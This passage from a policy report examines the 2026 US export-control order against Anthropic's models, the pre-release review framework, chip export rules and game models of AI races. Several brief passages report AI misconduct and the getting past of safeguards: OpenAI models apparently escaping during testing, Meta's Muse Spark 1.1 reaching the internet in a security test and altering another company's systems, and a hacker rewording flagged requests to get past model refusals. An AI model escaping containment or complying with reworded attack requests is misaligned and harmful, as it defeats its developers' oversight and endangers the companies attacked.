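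Commerce's best answer may be that letting a foreign company use Fable gives away part of the technology if the company can train its own model on Fable's outputs, which is known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that this argument would succeed in court. The rules on deemed exports exclude compiled programs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from one. Commerce could reply that distillation is more practical than reconstructing source code, but it would still be stretching a rule written for handing over technology.

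Commerce also chose odd legal grounds. One rule it cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That might justify keeping Mythos from the Chinese army, but it is a weak reason to cut off a business in Canada. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to rule on that claim.

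### Trusted partners

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5, the model that ordinary customers had been using, remained unavailable.

Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress in addressing the risks and had committed to working with the government on standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

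Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Fable came back with stricter safeguards, which more often passed requests to a weaker model, according to Londoño's *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Londoño, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

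On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had sent Lutnick 12 questions about the same issues (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They asked who would decide whether to restore access and by what criteria, and whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, for the same dangerous ability.

### The power to switch a model off

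The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were off within hours. If the bypass was as serious as Sacks claimed, acting quickly was valuable, because a public hearing would have given attackers time to use the bypass. Under SB 1047, California's attorney general would have had to go to court for a similar order. No government could have shut off an open-weight model like this.

But an official who can act within hours, in private and without published criteria, can also act for bad reasons. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, amid a dispute over military uses of Claude. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another libertarian think tank, said in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking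 down Anthropic".

Hegseth's reaction is a reason to suspect that the order was retaliation, but it isn't proof. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit a release, and it lifted Anthropic's restrictions fairly quickly. Both facts fit a real security concern better than retaliation. Still, the government had given Anthropic an order backed by the threat of prosecution rather than a request, and without published criteria nobody could check whether the difference was justified.

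The list of trusted partners creates a similar problem. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, gives a hypothetical example in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee for early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but if the list stays secret, the excluded committee might never find out.

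The order also set back security work by taking the models away from people who were using them to find and fix software flaws. Officials in Europe and other allied countries were frustrated that their access now depended on decisions in Washington. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

### Did open models make the order pointless?

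Chinese companies kept releasing open models while Anthropic's closed models were shut off. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi 2.7 Code about a week into the shutdown. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that export bans on frontier models were therefore a distraction, and that governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack.

Uren's main example was a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using two older closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker was not very skilled and edited his CV on the computer he used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged his requests only ten times, and he then reworded them and stressed that he had permission to do the work. Uren thought the hacker could now do the same with an open model on his own machine.

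This is good evidence that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, but the order concerned more advanced abilities, which open models did not yet have. The first open model that the British government's testers found comparable to Mythos 5 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out almost five months after the order. Restricting Mythos could therefore have given defenders some extra time.

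The case for restricting Fable depends more on the disputed bypass. If the bypass revealed only what GPT-5.5 could already find, the order achieved little, whatever open models could do. Commerce could have restricted GPT-5.5, also a closed model, in the same way, but didn't.

### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. A developer would be able to:

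- ask the government whether a model it was developing counted as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control, so the framework was designed around one kind of misuse. The framework would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in in July, because OpenAI's models escaped while the company was still testing them.

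The 30 days run until trusted partners get the model, not until the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it to themselves. A rejected draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). (BGR is a lobbying firm.)

OpenAI was the first company to delay a release under this emerging system. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

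### Is it a licensing system?

According to the executive order, its section on the framework does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress sees the action against Anthropic as a stark contradiction of that promise. Legally, though, the promise limits only what agencies can do under that section, and another clause preserves the powers they already have under other laws. Commerce used export law, so it didn't need authority under the framework.

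In practice, a company deciding whether to volunteer knows that Commerce may use export law if it refuses. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, concluded in *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026) that the administration had created a "de facto involuntary licensing" system, so this view was not limited to Trump's opponents. Londoño thought the arrangement might be worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency would at least have to explain its decisions and allow appeals.

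The administration's defenders can point out that no company has been punished simply for staying out of the framework, which did not exist when Commerce acted against Anthropic. The government's test might also be useful whatever one thinks of licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable system for reviewing models would need a way to measure when one has become dangerous. But because the test is classified, it gives developers little help in predicting the result, and the public cannot tell whether officials followed it.

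### What is known of the terms

The White House said it had finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the consolidation of presidential power, sued for the text, the list of participants and the legal basis. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) accepted that frontier models need rigorous testing but objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release them and which customers could have them, with no outside oversight.

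On 30 October the government told the group that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, citing national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal:

- a seven-page framework dated 31 July;
- 28 messages to AI companies, from 25 June to 17 September, naming partners cleared for early access;
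- a draft executive order from May, which was the only record offered on the framework's legal authority.

Officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished. The government said it took the names from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed partners and officials chose among them. Keeping the hacking test secret can be justified, since a developer who knew the test could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is harder to justify keeping the rules for companies secret.

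### Does it cover open models?

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. This wording leaves some doubt about whether an American company could get a review before publishing a model's weights, but Axios and others understood the system to exclude open models.

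The exemption makes some sense, because a review before release depends on cooperation and Chinese developers have little reason to give the US government early access. But it also lets a developer avoid the review by making its model harder to control.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and startups. It gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should excuse it from the tests that a closed model would face.

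MacCarthy wants the government to review open models too and ban those that fail. He answers the objection that criminals would download them anyway by arguing that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run the models on American cloud services, which a ban could reach. Like the cloud ban that officials considered in July, this ban would be less effective against smaller models such as GLM-5.3. MacCarthy also accepts that stopping foreign hosts would require cooperation with other governments, especially China's.

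## What do US chip export controls forbid, and how has the line moved?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic stretched export law to cover the use of software. The same law fits chips much better, because they are goods that have to be shipped across a border. Since October 2022, American companies, and many foreign companies whose chips depend on American technology, have needed a licence to send China chips above a certain level of processing power. The US government has changed the rules several times. In November 2025, for example, it was almost impossible to sell Nvidia's H200 legally to China, but two months later officials would consider applications.

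### What the controls were for

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave three main reasons for the original rule: China was using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, to design and test weapons such as nuclear bombs and hypersonic missiles, and to track its citizens with AI surveillance.

The concerns about weapons and surveillance are mostly concerns about misuse, though surveillance also helps a government keep power that nobody can check. The concern about military modernisation is mainly that power will become concentrated in Beijing. Misalignment was not among the stated purposes of the controls.

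The rule covered all of China, not just its army. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, made it hard to tell what a buyer would do with a chip. It reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so even an ordinary Chinese startup had little chance of a licence.

The rule took effect within two weeks, without the usual public consultation. When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised it a year later, some companies complained about the haste and complexity. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components.

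### How BIS measures a chip

BIS scores a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. The H200 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same either way. Using 8-bit operations, the scores of two Nvidia chips are:

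- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The main limit is 4,800. The H200 scores more than three times that, and the H20 about half.

BIS set this limit in 2022, but at first the rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip at the time but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test and kept the performance threshold, the National Law Review reported.

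BIS also wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Three chips that each score 4,700 would together score almost as much as one H200. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which divides a chip's score by the area of its silicon in square millimetres.

The 2023 rule created two classes of controlled chip, as Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains. The upper class is for the most powerful data-centre chips, and the lower one is for weaker chips that could still train large AI systems. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower class includes chips with either of these combinations:

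- a score from 2,400 up to 4,800, and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a score of at least 1,600, and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is about 2.9. It fell below the first threshold by 32 points and the second by 0.3. Nvidia had designed the chip for China, and these narrow margins show the drawback of a published threshold. Companies can use it to check what they may sell, but also to design chips that fall just below it.

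### The Diffusion Rule's three groups of countries

The 2023 revision also required licences for dozens of countries besides China, because chips sold there might end up in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further. Its AI Diffusion Rule, which also contained the control on closed model weights, divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
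|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Few limits |
| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, India, Israel, Singapore | Licences and a national ceiling |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none |

The basic ceiling for a country in the middle group was 790 million points of total processing performance through 2027. Each H200 counts for 15,832 points, so the ceiling allowed just under 50,000 of them. A country could get more by making an agreement with the US government, and approved companies had separate allowances.

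The rule made smuggling through third countries harder and kept most of the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. But it also gave Washington a say in the AI plans of many friendly governments. The European Commission immediately expressed concern because only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top group. Poland, which was left out of that group, also complained. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to China. Both companies had money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and Microsoft rents them out.

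These protests helped defeat the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, objecting that it burdened American companies and damaged diplomatic relations by treating dozens of countries as second-tier. The earlier controls on China remained in place.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

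In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below every published threshold. This time officials were concerned about how fast the chip could exchange data with its memory and with other chips, which total processing performance does not measure. A chip running a language model has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each new token, so a chip with fast memory can be good at running models even if it is poor at training them. The H20's memory was faster than that of the much more powerful H100.

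Nvidia expected the ban to cost it $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, arguing that the controls were handing the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading chip designer. In July the government agreed to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips to keep its developers dependent on American technology, and linked the decision to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales.

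The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, so the reversal helped Nvidia less than Huang had hoped. It still showed that the US government might allow sales in return for a share of the revenue.

### The H200 decision

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He had held a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in October, and said they discussed chip sales but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

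On 13 January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory below a certain speed. This includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. It excludes Blackwell chips such as the B200, which scores about 36,000. The conditions, as Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, describe them, are:

- the sale must not materially delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American customers;
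- total shipments to China must not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States;
- the seller must identify the chips' users, including remote ones, and the buyer may not resell the chips or let unauthorised people use them remotely;
- the chips must pass through an American laboratory for testing.

The laboratory visit also lets the government collect its 25%. Taiwan makes the chips, so they enter the United States as imports, and the government can charge a tariff on them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips don't go straight from Taiwan to China.

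Some researchers estimate that the rule would let China buy nearly a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, and about 20 times the basic allowance that the Diffusion Rule would have given Poland through 2027. The Trump administration had thrown out the Diffusion Rule partly because it was unfair to friendly countries. Eight months later, the administration offered China far more chips than most of those countries would have received under that rule.

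Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, doubt that anyone can enforce the conditions inside China. Buyers can hide behind shell companies or move the chips after import, and American inspectors have little power there.

### Dependence or denial?

Huang and David Sacks, the White House adviser, argue for selling chips to China because it keeps the country dependent on American technology. Programs written for Nvidia's chips take a lot of work to adapt to another company's, so developers who start with Nvidia tend to stay. If they can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, and their money and experience will help Huawei improve. Sales to China also pay for Nvidia's research.

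Nvidia gains from this policy, and so does the government, which takes a quarter of the proceeds. Sacks is a technology investor, and ABC News has reported that Trump owned Nvidia stock.

Tang and Tran found that the H200 policy did not appear to be changing China's plans to make its own chips. Beijing was reportedly approving imports selectively, in some cases only for companies that bought a minimum share of Chinese chips. The H200 might therefore help China through a shortage without making it dependent on US chips for long. Sacks acknowledged in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted independence.

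A deeper problem with the argument is that dependence gives Washington influence over China only if Washington can threaten to cut off supplies, and it has already done so several times. This gives Beijing a good reason to avoid becoming dependent, however cheap the chips are. Dependence could still benefit Nvidia, which wants customers whether or not they give Washington influence.

Three analysts made the case against exporting the H200 to China in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. Chris McGuire argued that chips were the only part of AI development in which the United States had a large lead, and that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. The scores support this, at 15,832 for the H200 and 2,368 for the other chip, a ratio of about 6.7. McGuire warned that three million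 H200s could at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026. The limit on shipments makes three million unlikely, but one million would still help China considerably.

Michael Horowitz pointed to research showing that China's military was seeking Nvidia chips. Zongyuan Zoe Liu stressed what the reversals teach Beijing. If Washington gives way under pressure, Chinese officials have less reason to fear the next restriction. (McGuire and Horowitz both served in the Biden administration, which introduced the controls.)

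Anthropic also supports strict controls. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling the H200 to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself, so it would benefit if fewer went to China. But Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, which makes it somewhat harder to dismiss Amodei's position as pure self-interest.

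Both camps can agree that the H200 helps China in the short run. They disagree about whether selling it slows the rise of Chinese chipmakers enough to offset that benefit. So far, Beijing's limits on imports suggest it does not.

### The November 2026 rule

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Nvidia reinstated him before the end of the month. Alice Huang had worked for Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. The episode made chips that reach China through other countries a much more urgent issue in Washington.

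A week after the resignation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new restrictions on such routes. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This fits reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Lutnick, who oversees BIS, disagreed about chip sales (China Money Network).

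The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would go elsewhere, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Exporters also need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equivalent to about 758 H200s.

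The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. But it also brought back part of that rule's approach, since all five countries had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle group. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, it sets no national ceilings and covers far fewer countries.

Buyers in the five countries don't need a licence if they belong to a group headquartered in the United States, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. The exemption strengthens the American firms that already lead in computing power, though BIS may have good reason to trust companies it can prosecute at home.

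### The bills in Congress

BIS can change its rules whenever an administration changes its mind. Critics in Congress want to put some limits into law, mainly through three bills:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more power over chip exports |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check whether exported chips have been diverted |
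| Match Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and maintenance of advanced chipmaking equipment for China |

Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists a fourth, the Remote Access Security Act, which deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The AI Overwatch Act would change less than its supporters imply. Trump has said he is not offering Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mainly stop him from reversing that position for 18 months. It would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. The Match Act could matter more in the long run, because without foreign equipment China will find it much harder to replace the chips it cannot buy. But it depends on allied governments, whose companies would lose sales.

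In July, supporters moved to add the three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that by November a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the defence bill included checks on diverted chips and a ban on exporting certain very powerful ones.

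Some conservatives opposed this. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the defence bill should leave out the chip limits because they would harm the American industry. But Huang's resignation had strengthened the other side, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke that day of a developing consensus for limiting exports.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed to attach the measures to the defence bill. As of early December, Congress had not voted on the final bill.

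Huang testified to Scott's committee the same day, two days after House lawmakers questioned him behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he conceded that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December (EconoTimes, *Lutnick Testimony Broadens Scrutiny of Nvidia’s China-Related Chip Risks*, 2026). Many lawmakers blame him for the administration's refusal to put dozens of Chinese companies on the Entity List.

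Huang's admission is a better argument for stronger enforcement than for a stricter threshold. Smugglers already ignore the current limit, and lowering it would give them more kinds of chip to smuggle. The Chip Security Act is therefore the bill most relevant to the scandal, though it also raises the hardest questions about control.

### Tracking chips after sale

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a message from a computer in a known place and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose BIS has licensed a chip for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a checking computer in Singapore. A reply could arrive in as little as 3 milliseconds. If someone had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

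A quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay a signal but can't make it travel faster than light. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it. A slow reply is less conclusive, because the network may be congested. Early versions of this technology can place a chip only within a few hundred miles, so they may not show which side of a border it is on. They are still useful for choosing which chips to inspect, especially those that stop replying.

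Tracking a chip's location cannot show who is using it. A chip in Kuala Lumpur would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it to train a model.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would let the Commerce Department accept periodic inspections of the buyer's premises instead of electronic tracking, as Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could have time to hide the evidence. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

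Whoever received the tracking data would know where much of the world's AI computing power is. The requirement is meant to locate smuggled chips in China, but it would also apply to lawful buyers in other countries. A government in Europe or India might not want the United States to know where its most important computers are, and hackers might want the data too.

The greater worry is that a channel for checking a chip could later be used to disable it. Nvidia has developed software that can report which country some of its chips are in, apparently only Blackwell models so far, and says the software cannot switch a chip off. But if future chips could be switched off remotely, whoever controlled the switch could shut down a foreign company's or government's AI. Downloading open weights would offer little protection, because the models would still need chips to run.

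Fear of such a switch could drive customers away even if none existed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied the chip had any. Beijing had its own reasons to discourage purchases, but friendly governments also have grounds for concern.

A narrow law could reduce this danger by allowing location checks, forbidding remote shutdown and limiting who sees the data. Tang and Tran report that some experts see promise in methods that would reveal very little about a chip's owner. The House committee's text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, which also issued the June order against Anthropic.

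## Do chip export controls slow an AI race or speed it up?

The controls have left China with far fewer AI chips than the United States, yet the best Chinese models trail the best public American ones by only a few months. The controls probably slow China down. Whether they make a race safer depends on what American developers do with their lead and how much hostility the controls create.

### The two arguments

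The case that controls slow a race has three premises:

- Developers need enormous computing power to train and run the strongest models.
- China can't soon make enough good chips to replace the ones it can't buy.
- A longer lead gives American developers time for safety work, because they can stop to test a model without losing first place.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) says the controls are meant to maximise America's advantage in AI, and that this advantage rests on chips alone. A country could maximise its advantage without doing any extra safety work, so the third premise needs separate support.

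The case that controls speed a race up has four premises:

- Without American chips, China will build its own and get more out of the ones it has.
- Chinese leaders will see the controls as hostile and treat AI as a contest.
- Hostility will make it harder for the two governments to agree on safety rules.
- American developers may use a longer lead to go faster.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that cutting off supplies will push China to develop its own chips and so weaken American leadership. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank that takes money from technology companies, agrees that broad chip bans hasten China's rise but still supports controls on chipmaking equipment. These critics and the supporters of strict controls mostly share the goal of keeping America ahead but disagree about how to do it. Much of the Washington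 debate is therefore about who wins the race rather than how dangerous it is.

### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of the danger of an AI race. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

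The winner's AI then works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can do one of two things:

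- It can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it on average.
- It can cut its own safety until it wins. This requires a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ.

The second team holds back as long as

*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ

Subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives *s* ≤ Δ / *e*. The leader wants to win as safely as it can, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / *e*, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

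With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would get a payoff of 0.3 by holding back and 0.4 by undercutting, so it would undercut. The table shows how export controls might change these numbers.

| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
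|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Controls lengthen the lead | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Controls also raise enmity to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Controls help in this model only if they increase the lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the benefit disappears if enmity also grows by half, to 0.75.

The result also depends on how hostile the rivals were to begin with. If enmity is already 1, the model's maximum, any increase in the lead makes the leader safer. The risk of provoking Beijing therefore matters less if Washington and Beijing already dread each other's victory as much as a disaster, and more if their relationship could still get much worse.

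Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If export controls make China more secretive, as critics often complain, that secrecy might make a race less risky. But Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, which is one of the best ways to reduce enmity.

### What the model leaves out

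The numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the enmity between two governments or put capability and safety on a common scale. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that a fuller model could include uncertain information and different levels of enmity between different teams.

In the model, the leader can use its lead only to improve safety. A real company can earn more by releasing a better AI system sooner, and a real government may want the largest military advantage it can get. The model therefore leaves out the worry that America will use its lead to go faster.

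A more awkward problem is that the formula depends on the gap between the leader and the company in second place, which is probably also American. If OpenAI and Anthropic are close together at the front, setting DeepSeek back by a year does not let either of them slow down. The lead over China matters only if something restrains the American companies together, such as a law on the pace of development.

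The model also assumes that only the winner's precautions matter. In reality, a team that is behind can also cause a disaster, and may be more reckless because it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect in a stylised game, which is weak evidence about governments. But it suggests that the controls could make American developers a little safer and Chinese ones less safe.

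Later models also change the structure of the race. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides it into many rounds. In each round a team can pay for safety, or skip it and move faster at the risk of a setback that wipes out its gains. *Falling Behind* has a similar structure. If *p* is the chance that a team that always skips safety loses everything, the average payoffs are:

| A team's choice | Rival is always safe | Rival always skips safety |
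|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always skips safety | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Suppose the risk *p* is 0.7. Against a safe rival, being reckless has a payoff of only about 36, which is less than the payoff from being safe. Against a reckless rival, being reckless has a payoff of about 20, compared with 5.4 for being safe. Mutual safety and mutual recklessness are both stable for any risk between about 0.52 and 0.92. Below that range only mutual recklessness is stable, and above it only mutual safety is.

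Hostility can affect the race even if it doesn't change how much either side fears losing. If export controls convince Chinese developers that Americans will race whatever happens, Chinese developers have a reason to race too. An agreement that each side could verify would have the opposite effect.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change their speed continuously, from a complete pause to a full sprint. When the danger is moderate, they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves. Patience and faster progress in safety research make pacing more likely. But racing can remain stable even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology, so buying time for research doesn't guarantee that anyone will slow down.

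*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues to companies that promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Sharing makes losing the race less bad, which is close to reducing enmity. Export controls do the opposite, because they signal to the other side that the winner intends to keep the benefits from it.

### Has China replaced the chips?

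China has replaced some of the chips, but not nearly enough. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total, Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

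Huawei is expected to remain about four years behind Nvidia in 2030. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because export controls keep the necessary lithography machines out of China. Chinese substitutes for those machines probably won't be ready until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips, stacking circuits on top of one another and linking 8,192 chips into one system. Nvidia will reportedly start stacking circuits two years before Huawei does.

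The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million AI processor dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024. Almost two years later, no Chinese company was making it in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not name the manufacturer.

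There are signs of faster progress. The Council on Foreign Relations had expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to produce a chip better than Nvidia's H200. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the training version of that chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Huawei also admitted that it couldn't meet demand.

*Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Critics of the controls can fairly say that domestic chips are replacing foreign ones. But a large market share is easier to win when the strongest competitor can't sell freely, and it doesn't mean that Chinese developers have all the chips they want.

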